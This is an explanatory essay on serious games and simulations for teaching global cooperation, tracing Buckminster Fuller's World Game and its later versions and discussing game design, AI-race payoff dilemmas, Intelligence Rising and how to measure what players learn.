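# Serious games and simulations for teaching global coordination and AI governance

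## What a serious game is and what it is made of

A serious game is one that people play mainly to learn something, explore a question or practise a decision, with entertainment as a side benefit. Schools, armies, companies and governments use them. In games about global cooperation, players represent countries or regions and try to solve problems that none of them can solve alone. The American designer Buckminster Fuller proposed an early example, the World Game, in the 1960s. More recent games deal with AI governance, which means the laws, agreements, standards and institutions that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Their players act as the states and companies racing to build AI.

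*Using the World Game to Internationalize* (Biggs, Finn and colleagues, 1997) describes a World Game session at Beaver College, played on a 70-by-35-foot world map with room for up to 200 players. Each team spoke for a region and began with that region's military, monetary and natural resources. Emory University hoped for 200 players when it staged a similar evening on 5 April 2001. *Workshop to open eyes to the world* (Rangus, 2001), in the university's newspaper, describes the plan for 100 people, each representing one per cent of humanity, or 60 million people, to stand in ten regions while others played international organisations and the press. About 70 people came, according to *Diplomacy is the name of Emory's World Game* (Rangus, 2001), which describes the game in enough detail to identify its parts.

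### The parts of a game

Every such game is built on a model, a simplified picture of how some part of the world works. Emory's model was mostly arithmetic. Early in the evening, the teams saw a chart showing that the world had 100 units of energy and 100 of food but needed 137 and 116, so trade could move the shortages between places but not remove them.

Players took their roles from cards that named a region and listed a few of its statistics, such as its literacy rate. Each team then emptied a basket of candles (energy), plastic food, play money, and paper cards for technology and natural resources. A sheet in the basket set the team's targets for food and energy. North America's basket was full, while sub-Saharan Africa's held little.

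Moves are whatever the rules let players do. At Emory, players bargained, swapped tokens and proposed solutions to problems such as an AIDS epidemic or deforestation. In at least some sessions they could also wage war, but Medard Gabel, who ran the institute behind the game, said in the Los Angeles Times' *This Game Anything but Child's Play* (1995) that it was very expensive.

Some of the teaching in Emory's game came simply from who knew what and when. About a third of the players drew cards with symbols instead of instructions. The hosts treated these players as illiterate, and they had to stay silent for the first three minutes of planning. Many were on the Asian, Indian and African teams, so those teams started planning with fewer people who could speak.

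Adjudication is the procedure for deciding what a player's action leads to. In one game, a player acting as a United Nations or World Bank official handed someone a problem, came back four minutes later and judged the answer. A good answer earned a yellow "well-being" card and a poor one a purple warning. In many games the facilitator, who runs the session, does the judging; in others, dice or a computer model determine the outcome.

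The evening ended with a debrief, the guided discussion in which players connect what happened in the game to the real world. It took about 15 minutes out of four and a half hours. Players called the game fun and educational. Someone also remarked on a feeling of nationalism within the teams, which was awkward in a game about cooperation and probably deserved more discussion.

Scholars and practitioners work with shorter lists. Meijer, Lukosch and colleagues (2025), in *Positioning Game Science for Gaming and Simulation*, get by with actors, rules and resources. NATO, in its wargaming handbook, looks for players who make decisions, friction that comes from the game's mechanics, and feedback on results. RAND Europe's *A focus on gaming for research*, a brochure from a policy research organisation, gives five characteristics: several independent decision-makers compete to achieve goals, in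 a situation that changes as they interact, under a set of rules, and the results do not directly affect the real world. ("Compete" is too narrow, and the same brochure later allows that games may be collaborative.)

None of these lists includes a debrief, which a teaching game needs, unlike a game for entertainment. Meijer and colleagues point out that any game abstracts from reality, and they make the facilitator responsible for linking the two.

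A gap in a game's model can teach players something false. In the last round at Emory, the Chinese team gave sub-Saharan Africa several natural-resources cards in exchange for kind words at the final press conference. Rangus notes that these cards were basically for show. China gave up nothing useful in the game, so a player who took the gift as a lesson in generosity between states would have been misled.

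### Names for overlapping things

The phrase "serious games" goes back to the American researcher Clark C. Abt, who published a book of that title in 1970. Wilkinson's *A Brief History of Serious Games* reports that most people trace the field's rise to Abt's creation of the term or to Ben Sawyer, who popularised it in 2002, though Wilkinson traces the idea of giving play a purpose back to Plato. Abt defined a game as essentially an activity in which two or more people make independent decisions and pursue their objectives within some set of limits. He considered a game serious if its designer had thought out an educational purpose for it and amusement was not the main aim. The term has since come to include games for research and planning.

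A simulation is a simplified working model of some part of the world that responds to what players do. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, defines the word more loosely as the imitation of a real process, system or actor, and so counts games as one kind of simulation. *Policy Games for Strategic Management* (Duke and Geurts, 2004) places games between free role-play and pure computer simulation. A game adds scenarios, prescribed steps and props such as boards and cards to the roles found in free role-play, and it portrays reality more carefully. In a pure computer simulation the machine works out everything that happens, whereas in a game the players produce at least part of the behaviour, though many games also contain a computer model.

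A game's scoring determines whether it is cooperative. In a cooperative game, the players win or lose together. Game theorists use the term differently, for games in which players can make binding agreements. In a mixed-motive game, the players share some interests and conflict over others. Emory's evening was a mixed-motive game because every region could gain from a trade, but each had its own energy target and the world was 37 units short.

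The military terms cause more confusion. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to an unfolding scenario. A wargame is a game of conflict between opposing sides, whose decisions change what happens next. Wargame Developments' *Wargaming* quotes two definitions of the term. The designer Peter Perla limits it to models of warfare played without real forces, while a later definition by Graham Longley-Brown includes any structured "adversarial situations". Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub arranges its work on a spectrum from facilitated discussion through the tabletop exercise to the full adversarial wargame. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) treats the tabletop exercise as one type of wargame. It describes the exercise as longer than a "decision game",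 which takes an hour or two, and far cheaper than a full-scale wargame, which can last a week and take a year to plan.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their game, Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, but it is also a serious game, a simulation and a mixed-motive game. Its players act for states and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. The game has budgets, victory conditions and a way for everyone to lose at once.

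### Three purposes

People run these games to teach the players, to explore what might happen, or to support a decision. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) similarly distinguish between teaching, exploration and analysis, by which they mean collecting data to answer a specific question. They complain that people often confuse exploration with analysis. The three purposes call for different designs, so a game that serves one well can serve another badly.

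The designer of a teaching game usually knows the lesson beforehand. Bartels, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, describes the "mini-games" that American instructors use to teach a single concept. These take 10 to 15 minutes and often involve one decision with a handful of options. The instructor invents the whole world in which the students act, so the games teach an idea efficiently but are nearly useless for discovering anything the instructor did not already know.

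The World Game has the same limitation on a larger scale. One of the Beaver College students wrote that players learn that compromise and negotiation, rather than war, benefit both sides. If the college used the rules that Gabel had described two years earlier, the designers had built that conclusion into the game when they set the penalty for war. The lesson may be worth teaching, but it is not evidence of how real states fare.

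Games meant for exploration need looser rules and better-informed players. Bartels says larger role-playing games let participants bring in their own experience, so a room of specialists can exchange a great deal of knowledge quickly. The same openness is risky with novices, because they may learn incorrect things that play deeply reinforces, and the instructor cannot listen to every conversation to catch the errors. A game that works well for officials and engineers can therefore mislead first-year students unless a careful debrief follows.

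Goldblum and Reddie think that most existing wargames are poorly suited to supporting decisions. Organisers generally run them once, which shows only one possible future and gives nothing to compare it against. A "white cell" of staff also steers events between rounds, so in the worst case a sponsor could get the outcome it wanted. Goldblum and Reddie propose controlled experiments instead, in which researchers run the game many times, assign players to groups at random, and change one thing between groups. Their team did this with SIGNAL, a game in which the researchers control which weapons each player's cards allow. They found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. The need for comparable runs limited some of the designers' creativity.

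Bartels offers a finer division of the games that inform policy, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise from a 2020 study of hers.

- System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a problem. One might ask engineers and diplomats how they think an AI accident would spread across borders.
- Alternative conditions games change the situation and compare what players decide, for instance by running the same accident with and without a hotline between the governments.
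- Innovation games look for options that nobody has yet proposed.
- Evaluation games judge players' actions against a standard, such as a draft emergency plan.

It makes sense to demand repeated, controlled runs for the hotline comparison, because it makes a claim about cause and effect. The demand makes much less sense for innovation games. RAND Europe says the idea for the real hotline between Washington and Moscow came from a RAND game in 1961. RAND Europe has an interest in promoting this history, but if the account is right, one uncontrolled game was enough, because officials could judge the idea on its merits afterwards. Schwabe (1994) writes in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming is "not a solution method" and that a good game yields better understanding, a modest view that covers most cases.

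### The problem that cooperation games set

Most games about global cooperation contain a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, even though all would do better if all cooperated. Suppose two countries are each building a powerful AI system. Each can either test its system thoroughly before using it or rush. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

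| | Country B tests | Country B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Country A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If country B tests, country A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. Rushing is better for A whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. So both rush and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Bartels calls perhaps the best-known classroom mini-game. Students can follow the logic on paper, but instructors have them play the game to let them observe what shapes their own choices.

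The two countries already have a shared interest, since both prefer 3 points each to 1 each, but that doesn't stop them from rushing. One solution is to change the payoffs. If a treaty with inspections takes 2 points from any country that rushes, rushing brings 2 instead of 4 when the other side tests, and minus 1 instead of 1 when it rushes, so testing becomes the better choice in both cases. The other solution is to change what the countries care about. If each valued the other's points as much as its own, it would compare totals, and testing would win by 6 to 4 if the other side tests and by 4 to 2 if it rushes. The countries would then have shared values, meaning ends they hold in common, and would need no inspectors. It is much harder to know whether an evening's play can move people toward shared values than whether it can teach them to read the payoff table.

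In AI governance, this dilemma arises between companies as well as between states. A company that delays a product to test it may lose customers to one that does not, and a government that makes its companies wait may see another country pull ahead. Rules that bind only one party therefore leave the others with reason to rush. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising and concluded that good outcomes almost always require coordination between companies and nations that have strong incentives to compete. The three facilitators behind that conclusion had also helped design the game and ruled on the players' actions, and they acknowledge that this pushed the stories in particular directions. The conclusion is plausible, but it may partly reflect the game's rules.

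## The World Game and its successive versions

Buckminster Fuller believed that states fought over resources because their leaders wrongly thought the world had too few to go round, and that people would cooperate once they could see there was enough. He proposed the World Game to show them this. His approach relied on information, whereas the two countries in the payoff table could stop rushing if someone changed the payoffs or if they came to value each other's points. Since 1969 organisers have used the name for a summer seminar, a four-hour bargaining session and an online class, and these differ enough that what is true of one may not be true of another.

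### Fuller's proposal

Fuller, who died in 1983, was best known for the geodesic dome, a light rounded shell built from triangles. His case for the game began with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who held that population grows faster than the food supply. Fuller thought governments still planned on that assumption and armed themselves to fight over whatever was left. In *R. Buckminster Fuller*, a 1971 magazine interview, he told Richards that his time in the Navy had convinced him Malthus was out of date. Warships, he said, had refrigeration, electric generators and desalination some fifty years before people on land did, and Malthus had known nothing about freezing food and shipping it to the hungry. The United States, NATO, Russia and China were together spending about $200 billion a year on their armed forces. Fuller reckoned that the same resources, spent on people's needs, would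 bring everyone economic success within 25 years.

Gabel, who took part in the 1969 seminar, describes how Fuller imagined the game being played in *Buckminster Fuller and the Game of the World* (2001). The aim was to "make the world work" for all of humanity as fast as possible, "through spontaneous cooperation" and without harming the environment or anyone. Players of any nationality or ideology would work on one problem, such as hunger, for perhaps a week. A team that showed how to end hunger in ten years with existing technology and known resources would win the first round. The second round would go to a team that could do it sooner, more cheaply, or while also providing clean water, and the third to a team that improved on that. Play would then move to energy, health or education and eventually return to food. Players in this version do not represent countries. Teams may compete, but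 only to produce the better plan, and the losing team gives up nothing when another team finds a better way to end hunger.

Accounts of when Fuller conceived the World Game span half a century. He told Richards that he began in 1917, in the Navy, and adopted the game in 1927. World Game Workshop, a site belonging to the game's present owner, dates the origin to the late 1940s and traces it to his study of war games at the US Naval War College. Literal's *World Game Series* traces the published documents to July 1961, when Fuller asked the International Union of Architects to have architecture schools spend ten years on the design problem of making the world's resources serve everyone. He said they then served 40 per cent of humanity. *Buckminster Fuller's World Game and Its Legacy* (Stott, 2022) dates Fuller's proposal of the game to 1964. The Los Angeles Times gives the late 1960s, after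 Fuller was aghast to discover the Pentagon playing war games. The title of *The world game at 20* (Gabel, 1987) implies 1967.

Most of these dates can be right, because they refer to different stages: Fuller's idea as a young sailor, his proposal to architects, and a game with players. The earliest dates rest on Fuller's own memory, and he liked to present his life's work as a single project.

For the game's board, Fuller used his Dymaxion map, which he had patented in 1946. He transferred the globe to a solid with flat faces and then unfolded it. The cuts run through the oceans, so the continents stay almost joined, and land keeps its relative size and shape better than on the usual classroom maps. As the Schumacher Center for New Economics' *The World Game History* explains, the map has no fixed top or bottom and gives no continent a privileged position, which suited players who had to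 think about the planet as one system.

Fuller designed the dome for the American pavilion at Expo 67, the world's fair in Montreal, and wanted the game inside it. The dome was built, but the US Information Agency rejected the exhibit as too "revolutionary", according to World Game Workshop, which cites no agency document for the word. A reader's notes on Stott's book, posted as *buckminster fuller's world game and its legacy*, quote his description of an installation that Fuller's circle planned. A large relief map would lie beneath a roof on four seventy-foot columns. Visitors would look down from catwalks while players at personal consoles called up data, asked questions and tested solutions.

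### The New York seminar of 1969

The first players worked by hand in a seminar at the New York Studio School in Greenwich Village. Schlossberg (2018), in *What I Learned About Experience Design From Buckminster Fuller*, recalls directing them. He wrote the proposal that won money from the Rockefeller Foundation and IBM, then interviewed and chose the participants. Fuller, Schlossberg and Gildesgame (1969), in *World Game report*, date the seminar from 12 June to 31 July, or seven weeks, although another account gives eight. Accounts also differ on whether 26 or 28 people took part, and the higher figure includes Fuller.

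The notes on Stott's book give four steps of play:

1. Inventory: players choose a resource and find out how much of it exists and where.
2. Trend: they project those figures forward.
3. Strategy: they look for general principles and ways to use the resource better.
4. Scenario-building: they combine the strategies into a picture of the whole planet's development.

Cooperation was the main rule. The only penalty was disqualification, for any player who tried to dominate another or introduced competition.

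The players began with energy. They calculated a person's needs in calories and protein, and in kilowatt-hours for everything outside the body, and graphed both from 1965 to 1980. On existing trends, most of the world would barely reach a minimum. They then sought a way to give everyone at least 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year by 1980, roughly what Europeans had in the late 1960s. They proposed generating and transmitting power more efficiently and sending off-peak power across time zones.

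To test the time-zone idea with invented numbers, suppose two regions on opposite sides of the earth each need 100 units of power by day and 40 by night. Separately, they need plants for 200 units in total. If a cable joins them, they never need more than 140 at once, because one region's day is the other's night. The same 200 units of plant could then serve about 43 per cent more demand. World Game Workshop's *Discovering Humanity's Options For Success* quotes a bolder claim that Fuller made later, that linking the networks would double the world's generating capacity overnight. In this example, doubling would require regions that used no power at night and cables that lost none. The calculation also ignores who owns the cable and what happens if the regions fall out, when each depends on the other for daytime power.

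The players had two Dymaxion maps, each ten feet by fifteen, with transparent overlays for resources and networks. They also drew a triangular chart four feet high and sixty feet long. One axis listed 22 areas of the world and their countries. Another ran in five-year steps from 1965 to 2000 and held figures such as population and protein intake. The last had room for twenty trends, and they used thirteen, including life expectancy, arable land and amounts of copper. Schlossberg noted that the players were uneasy about how much data they needed but could not get. Their scenarios included electric cars, biofuels, power sent by laser beam and a guaranteed income for everyone on earth.

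The game had no winner. The nearest thing to a score was whether a plan could, on paper, get everybody to 2,000 kilowatt-hours. Max Ackerman, a graduate assistant on the project, thought this might be a new kind of game theory, beyond mixed-motive games, in which people with enough to live on would turn to higher things. But the participants did not get that attitude from playing. The organisers picked people who wanted to work on the problem and could expel anyone who competed, so sharing the goal was a condition of entry. The seminar therefore can't show whether a game creates shared values, though it does show what people who already have them might do in seven weeks.

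### Carbondale and the computer

In the summer of 1970, 34 people attended a further eight-week workshop at Southern Illinois University at Carbondale, where Fuller was based. They met mainly to build the game itself as a tool that others could use. Earlier players had tried to chart the world's critical variables on paper, but the charts grew so large that readers lost sight of the whole they were meant to show.

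One group modelled what people need from outside their own bodies, and another modelled the flows of matter and energy through nature and industry. A third built Dymaxia, a board game set on an invented toy world, which related geography and environment to population distribution. All three struggled over how much detail to include. A modeller can treat a person's diet as 3,000 calories and 45 grams of protein a day, or include everything down to the salad dressing. The participants admitted that their models handled population, food and energy in very general terms. They also often found loops that did not close, where a change in one part of the model should eventually have affected its cause but did not.

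The workshop participants planned to do this work by computer. They installed SIMSCRIPT II, a simulation language from RAND with commands close to ordinary English, on the university's IBM machine and ran a class in it. SIMSCRIPT ran about three times slower there than on a larger IBM model, and users could store very little data. So they proposed buying a PDP-10 computer, which up to 63 people could use at once, some from terminals in other cities. The basic system would cost about $455,000 and a graphics display another $198,000. They hoped to pay for part of it by writing a version of SIMSCRIPT for the manufacturer, and they set delivery for June 1971.

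Fuller wanted a much larger facility than the PDP-10 provided. His proposed World Resources Simulation Center would stand on the university's Edwardsville campus, where projectors would cover the inside of a dome with data and players would sit in pilots' chairs. He assumed that people make better decisions as their visual surroundings become more intense. Shubik and Brewer (1972), in *Reviews of Selected Books and Articles on Gaming and Simulation*, put the price of the computer game at $16 million. A congressman from Illinois introduced a bill for federal money in May 1970, and the state offered matching funds of up to $4 million. Fuller told a Senate subcommittee that the game would be so photogenic that television stations around the world would keep showing it.

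Shubik, an economist, and Brewer, a RAND social scientist, called this "a potpourri of pitchmanship". Their most precise complaint was about game theory. Fuller had told the senators that, according to John von Neumann's theory, one side or the other must ultimately die, by war or starvation. Von Neumann had worked out what each player should do in a two-person zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but he and his co-author Oskar Morgenstern had never claimed that the world was such a game. Shubik and Brewer were right about this, and the mistake matters because Fuller presented the World Game as the refutation of a doctrine that von Neumann did not hold. They were also sceptical of all large models of society, so part of their objection would have applied to a more careful proposal. They were reviewing Fuller's speeches and the press coverage, and did not discuss what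 the players in New York had done.

The publicity that annoyed them included a Mother Earth News report, about a year into the game, that it "already predicts a glorious, prosperous future for humanity". The players were still short of data at the time. Columbia GSAPP's *Buckminster Fuller's World Game* (2015), the text for an exhibition at Columbia University's architecture school, concludes that the game remained "largely speculative and pedagogical" throughout Fuller's life. The teaching did spread. Fuller told Richards that 14 universities offered the game as a credit course, and the notes on Stott's book describe one at Pace College called Dynamics of Change.

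### Regional teams

Howard Brown and Medard Gabel set up the World Game Institute with Fuller in 1972. The version that most people have played came from this institute in 1986, after Fuller's death, with money from the Ford Foundation and other donors. It took four hours. The present owner, the Schumacher Center, is inconsistent about who made it. World Game Workshop credits the World Game Institute, while another page from the Schumacher Center for a New Economics credits the Buckminster Fuller Institute. The World Game Institute is the better candidate, since the Los Angeles Times found Gabel running it in 1995 and organising up to 175 games a year. (Students at the University of Manitoba devised a similar floor-map game, the Global Change Game, in 1991.)

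The session that Biggs and colleagues describe at Beaver College followed the institute's design. The college wanted participants to understand global issues better and take more interest in making the campus international, and it wanted a basis for later activities. Before play, the staff presented a timeline showing how short human history is compared with the age of the earth. Players then took their places on the floor map. According to Design Science Lab, the institute's usual map came from American military flight charts at a scale of 1 to 2,000,000. If players used that map, one long step covered about 1,500 kilometres.

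Most players belonged to regional teams. Others represented bodies such as the World Bank, which served as helpers and mediators, or worked as the world's press. The game had three rounds of discussion, negotiation and reporting. Teams dealt with conflict, debt and the division of scarce resources, and facilitators interrupted with figures on population, health, food and energy. A region earned a Well-Being card if it solved a problem or took the initiative on a policy that would improve the quality of life. Biggs and colleagues don't explain how anyone decided that a team had solved a problem. The larger regions had so many problems that they needed a strategy for ranking them, and only some teams had enough people to divide the work.

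Wendy Huang, a student who played the press, gathered news from the regions during each round and reported it before the next. She found that everyone depended on the press for news of the other regions, and that the reporters became something like coordinators. A player in San Diego in 1995 had the same job. In *On the Fuller Centennial 1995*, the player recalls roaming the map with a baby strapped to their back, with instructions to condense the chaos into short stories and add some levity if possible. The debrief at Beaver followed the third round.

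San Diego hosted several games that July. San Diego Earth Times' *R. Buckminster Fuller centenary celebration* advertised places at $50 for about 100 players, each representing one per cent of humanity. The Los Angeles Times reported some of the bargaining. The player acting for the World Bank offered Latin America a loan in return for natural resources or technology, and the Latin American player replied that her team had to define its needs first. When someone suggested doing more for the health of women and children, the player for China and East Asia answered that they couldn't until they had food and water.

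The game was by then very different from the Studio School version. Howard Brown founded the company o.s. Earth in 2000, and it bought the institute's working assets the next year. It kept the regional teams and made the trading more formal.

| | 1969 seminar | 1986 workshop | o.s. Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Enough energy and food for everyone | Solve one's region's problems and the world's | Meet targets in health and food, education, technology, environment and human rights |
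| **Players** | 26 to 28, as one group | Up to 200, in regions, agencies and the press | 20 teams: ten regions, four companies, four agencies, the UN and the press |
| **Data** | Overlays and a sixty-foot chart | Facts from facilitators, tokens for resources | Slides and cards |
| **Moves** | Research, project, combine | Bargain, trade, propose policies | Buy solution cards with large poker chips |
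| **Length** | Seven weeks | Four hours | Three 20-minute trading rounds, plus briefing and reflection |
| **Scoring** | A threshold for the whole world | Well-Being cards | Solution cards plus money |

Having many teams instead of one changes what counts as a solution. Suppose one region has 40 spare units of food and another is 40 short. The seminar's players would draw an arrow between them and go on to the next problem. In the workshop, the region with the surplus can ask a price, the hungry region may have nothing the other wants, and a loan from the World Bank may leave it without the resources it will need in the next round, so people can go hungry even though there is enough food. While the players in 1969 asked whether the planet could support everyone, players from 1986 on found out how hard it is to agree on a division even when it can.

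Some workshops departed further from Fuller's idea. The Emory session began with shortages of energy and food, and so came close to the Malthusian picture that Fuller had invented the game to refute. Perhaps the designers thought that shortages made for better bargaining.

The workshop reintroduced politics, but only between regions. Each team of students set its region's policy by discussion, with no voters, no rival ministries and no one who would go hungry. A player could give away the region's grain and be applauded for it at the press conference.

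o.s. Earth's scoring introduced a different distortion. The rounds stood for thirty years, so a minute of bargaining covered six months. Organisers scored each region by adding its cards to its money, and rich regions such as Europe, North America and Japan started with about 110 to 140 points. A rich team could finish with a high total after helping nobody, and a poor one could do brilliantly and still come out below it. Counting each region's gain since the start would have been a better guide to how well people played. Selling human rights as a card, alongside technology, also encouraged players to see a political struggle as a purchase.

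### The game in 2026

The Schumacher Center acquired the rights in 2019. Greg Watson, its director of policy and systems design, and Elizabeth Thompson, a former head of the Buckminster Fuller Institute, took on the redesign of the workshop around live data, which the center still described as work in progress in April 2026. In January 2026, World Game Workshop described its workshops in the future tense, and its one current project was a campaign for Fuller's worldwide electricity grid. *The World Game* (Fuller, 1971) describes the game as a tool for planning the use of resources. The Buckminster Fuller Institute still hosts that document, but as of August 2026 it listed the game among Fuller's ideas and not among its own programmes.

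The version teachers could book in 2026 was WorldGame 2.0, which the nonprofit EarthGame launched in June 2021. Design Science Lab describes it as an online game for 15 to 50 or more players, lasting three to four hours, in which regional teams try to raise living standards while dealing with global warming, environmental damage and threats to peace. Teams meet in separate online rooms. In March 2026 EarthGame offered a one-year licence for up to 100 students for $199, or a session run by its own staff for $500 to $1,500. EarthGame describes no scoring system.

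EarthGame also sells the game together with a Global Solutions Lab, which lasts from two weeks to a semester. Students play first to see how the world's problems connect, then spend the lab designing real projects. Those at the annual lab present their projects to people from the United Nations, companies and charities. This format reunites the two halves of the World Game's history, following an afternoon of bargaining with a long stretch of planning in Fuller's manner. It is probably the most sensible of the designs for schools, since players have time to check whether their deals would work.

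### Could better information replace politics?

Fuller told Richards that he designed the game around "getting total information" and putting people in the right environment, so that they would "do the logical things". In Gabel's account, the fullest version of the argument, players would have a better inventory of the world's resources and needs than elected officials have. They would use it to find plans that worked for everyone, which a free press would publish, and public support would grow until politicians had to follow. Gabel compares this with an emergency, when people who know the situation and see what needs doing cooperate. The Buckminster Fuller Institute's *World Game* repeats much of Gabel's case word for word, so it adds no independent support. A World Game activity book, quoted in Brainsturbator's *Bucky Fuller & his World Game* (2011), went further and declared all political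 theories "completely obsolete" because they rested on the assumption that there was not enough for both you and me.

The argument works when ignorance is the obstacle. If two countries are quarrelling over a river because neither knows about an aquifer, a map of the aquifer might end the quarrel. But each country in the payoff table knows every number in it and still rushes, and better data would only confirm that rushing is in its interest. The comparison with emergencies doesn't help much either, because people in a flood usually have little to gain by refusing to cooperate, while countries in a race have a great deal to gain.

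According to the notes on Stott's book, an audience member at the 1969 seminar's public demonstration said that any plan would have to operate under existing political conditions, and asked how the players could carry it out without politics. Gabel replied that they were playing a "mountain-climbing game", to show that everybody could reach the top. Schlossberg wrote in his diary that the players had told the audience they were only exploring whether it was feasible to provide for everyone by 2000, not planning implementation. This is a fair answer for the seminar, because some people oppose aid or disarmament in the belief that the world cannot feed everyone, and a credible plan would remove that objection. But it does not support Fuller's larger claim, since the players were conceding that somebody else would have to do the politics.

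Later critics argue that the game was itself political. Stott reports the view that Fuller's talk of one humanity hid how unevenly countries cause and suffer environmental damage, and that his global system assumed American control of the computers and infrastructure. In Nisbet's account, most people's ecological responsibility shrinks to following rules set from above in the name of efficiency. Massey argues that Fuller's trust in the objectivity of computers "legitimated new forms of control". Columbia GSAPP's exhibition text compares the planned World Game centres to cold war command posts, with maps that drew on American and Russian spy satellites, and Blackwell's synopsis of Wasiuta's book on the game makes the same comparison.

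Stott also makes a plainer criticism that is harder to answer. The players had no occasion to ask who had collected their figures, or whether the figures measured what people need. The target was 2,000 kilowatt-hours, for example, but one player thought 1,500 was enough for people to become "truly conscious". The number they chose would determine how many power stations to build and how much the rich would have to share, but they could not work it out from an inventory of the world's coal and rivers. People normally settle such disagreements about ends through politics.

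Gabel's reply to the charge of naivety is that Fuller looks naive only to someone who pictures the 1960s, before personal computers and the internet. Fuller was right that the tools would arrive. But governments still haggle over who pays to cut emissions, even though cheap public data about the world is now widely available. Gabel's reply therefore addresses whether people can get the information, but not whether it changes what states do. Stott's defence is better. He argues that the seminar's players were amateurs who knew their data was poor and their models crude but carried on anyway, which led them back towards politics and education. He concludes that the game was never as technocratic in practice as in Fuller's drawings. This is convincing as history, but it depends on separating the players from Fuller.

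### What anyone has measured

World Game Workshop says that nearly 250,000 people in 48 American states and 35 countries had played by 2001, through more than 2,000 paying clients. That is about 125 players per client, which is plausible for the format. The client count shows that schools and companies would pay for the game, and the Los Angeles Times reported that some companies bought it to improve their employees' interpersonal skills. The attendance figure does not measure what players learned.

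None of these accounts of the game, by its owners, players or critics, reports a controlled study or a dissertation on its effects. The most detailed evidence is in the Beaver College paper, which concludes that "a great deal of learning took place". It relies on comments by its five authors: the game's administrator, a professor and three students. Biggs, the professor, passes on what other students told him. They had learned some geography and seen how unevenly the world's people and resources are distributed. They had also found it hard to negotiate, both within their own region and with others, and decided that there were no simple solutions. The remark about negotiation is the most interesting, because a game that only made its players feel successful would not have produced it.

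In the same 1972 volume, Shubik and Brewer complained that Clark Abt's *Serious Games* did not address what players still know two weeks after a game. Janice Finn, who administered the Beaver session, partly answers this by reporting that weeks later students were still thinking about how the negotiations had worked or failed. But this is an organizer's account, and nobody tested the students before and after the session or compared them with others who had spent the same four hours on a lecture and an atlas.

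The only evidence on shared values is a remark by Huang, who wrote that she no longer saw herself as just an American citizen "but also as a citizen of the world". She may well have meant it, but she was one volunteer writing for a paper that recommends the game. Someone who sees herself as a citizen of the world can still bargain hard for her region, and the paper does not report how Huang would have played the next time.

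## Choosing what the players should learn

Wendy Huang left the Beaver College session feeling like a citizen of the world. The college had set other aims for the game, so her new feeling was not a measure of whether the game had succeeded. A designer who wants to find out whether a game works has to first name the intended change as something players will be able to do, predict or choose afterwards.

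The World Game's present owner has a vaguer aim. World Game Workshop's *Global Systems Literacy* describes a primary goal of the workshops as improving the public's understanding of what drives the global patterns that shape everyday life. It supports this goal with Fuller's 1963 complaint that people focus on local tensions, which are only the surface of larger problems. Fuller may well have been right, but the aim includes no task that only someone with this understanding could do, so no result could show that the workshops had failed to meet it.

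### Six possible aims

A game about global cooperation might try to change a player in at least six ways, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

| Aim | Example from AI governance | What would count as evidence | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about interdependence | Which countries make the parts and machines behind advanced chips | Right answers, weeks later, to questions the player could not answer before | Right answers during the debrief |
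| Understanding of feedback and delay | Why a safety rule can arrive too late | A correct forecast for a case the player has not seen | Repeating the facilitator's explanation |
| Negotiating skill | Trading inspection rights for access to research | Better agreements in a new case, against people who never played | A good deal in the game itself |
| Seeing another party's position | How Beijing would read a draft from Washington | Correct predictions of what that party will accept | Saying that one understands them better |
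| Trust in particular people | Two officials who may one day have to call each other | One of them later takes a risk that depends on the other | Warm remarks at the end |
| Commitment to common ends | Caring whether an accident harms the other country | A choice that costs the player something, with nobody there to applaud | Agreeing that cooperation matters |

Feedback means that a change eventually affects its own cause, and delay is the time this takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the capability of AI systems doubles every four months and a regulator needs a year to turn an accident into a test standard. Capability doubles three times before the standard arrives, so the standard applies to systems eight times as capable as the one that failed. Players who understand this, rather than just memorising the story, can work out that a regulator who takes six months would still face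 systems nearly three times as capable.

Some of these aims conflict. A game that rewards bluffing may improve the players' negotiating but reduce their trust in each other. Trust is also limited because it is between particular people, who eventually leave their posts. At their summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump told Xi Jinping that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, noted that Trump then had two years left in office. Building trust is a sensible aim for a game between officials who will deal with each other again, but it is much less useful for students who will part when their course ends.

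### Does cooperation need shared values?

The last aim in the table is the most ambitious. Whether a designer should attempt it depends partly on whether states need shared goals to cooperate.

*Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (Buchan, Brewer and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which people in six countries divided tokens between themselves, a local pool and a worldwide pool. Those who identified more strongly with the world as a whole gave more to the worldwide pool, even after the researchers accounted for what each person expected others to give. This matters because, in the payoff table for the two countries building AI, a country that fully expects the other to test still does better by rushing. Expecting others to cooperate is therefore not enough, and a global identity seems to supply some of the missing motive. However, the evidence is a correlation, and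 it comes from ordinary people playing for small sums.

Sharing an end does not always help, either. In Immanuel Kant's example, Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V both wanted Milan. Two governments that both want to be first in AI share an end in the same way. So the ends have to include the other party's welfare, which is difficult because the people who sign agreements act on behalf of others. An American negotiator may see herself as a citizen of the world, but she still answers to a government that answers to American voters. Defenders of the view can reply that voters' loyalties limit what she may offer, so a change in those loyalties would change her instructions. That is a good reply, but it requires a whole population to change, which is a lot to expect from games.

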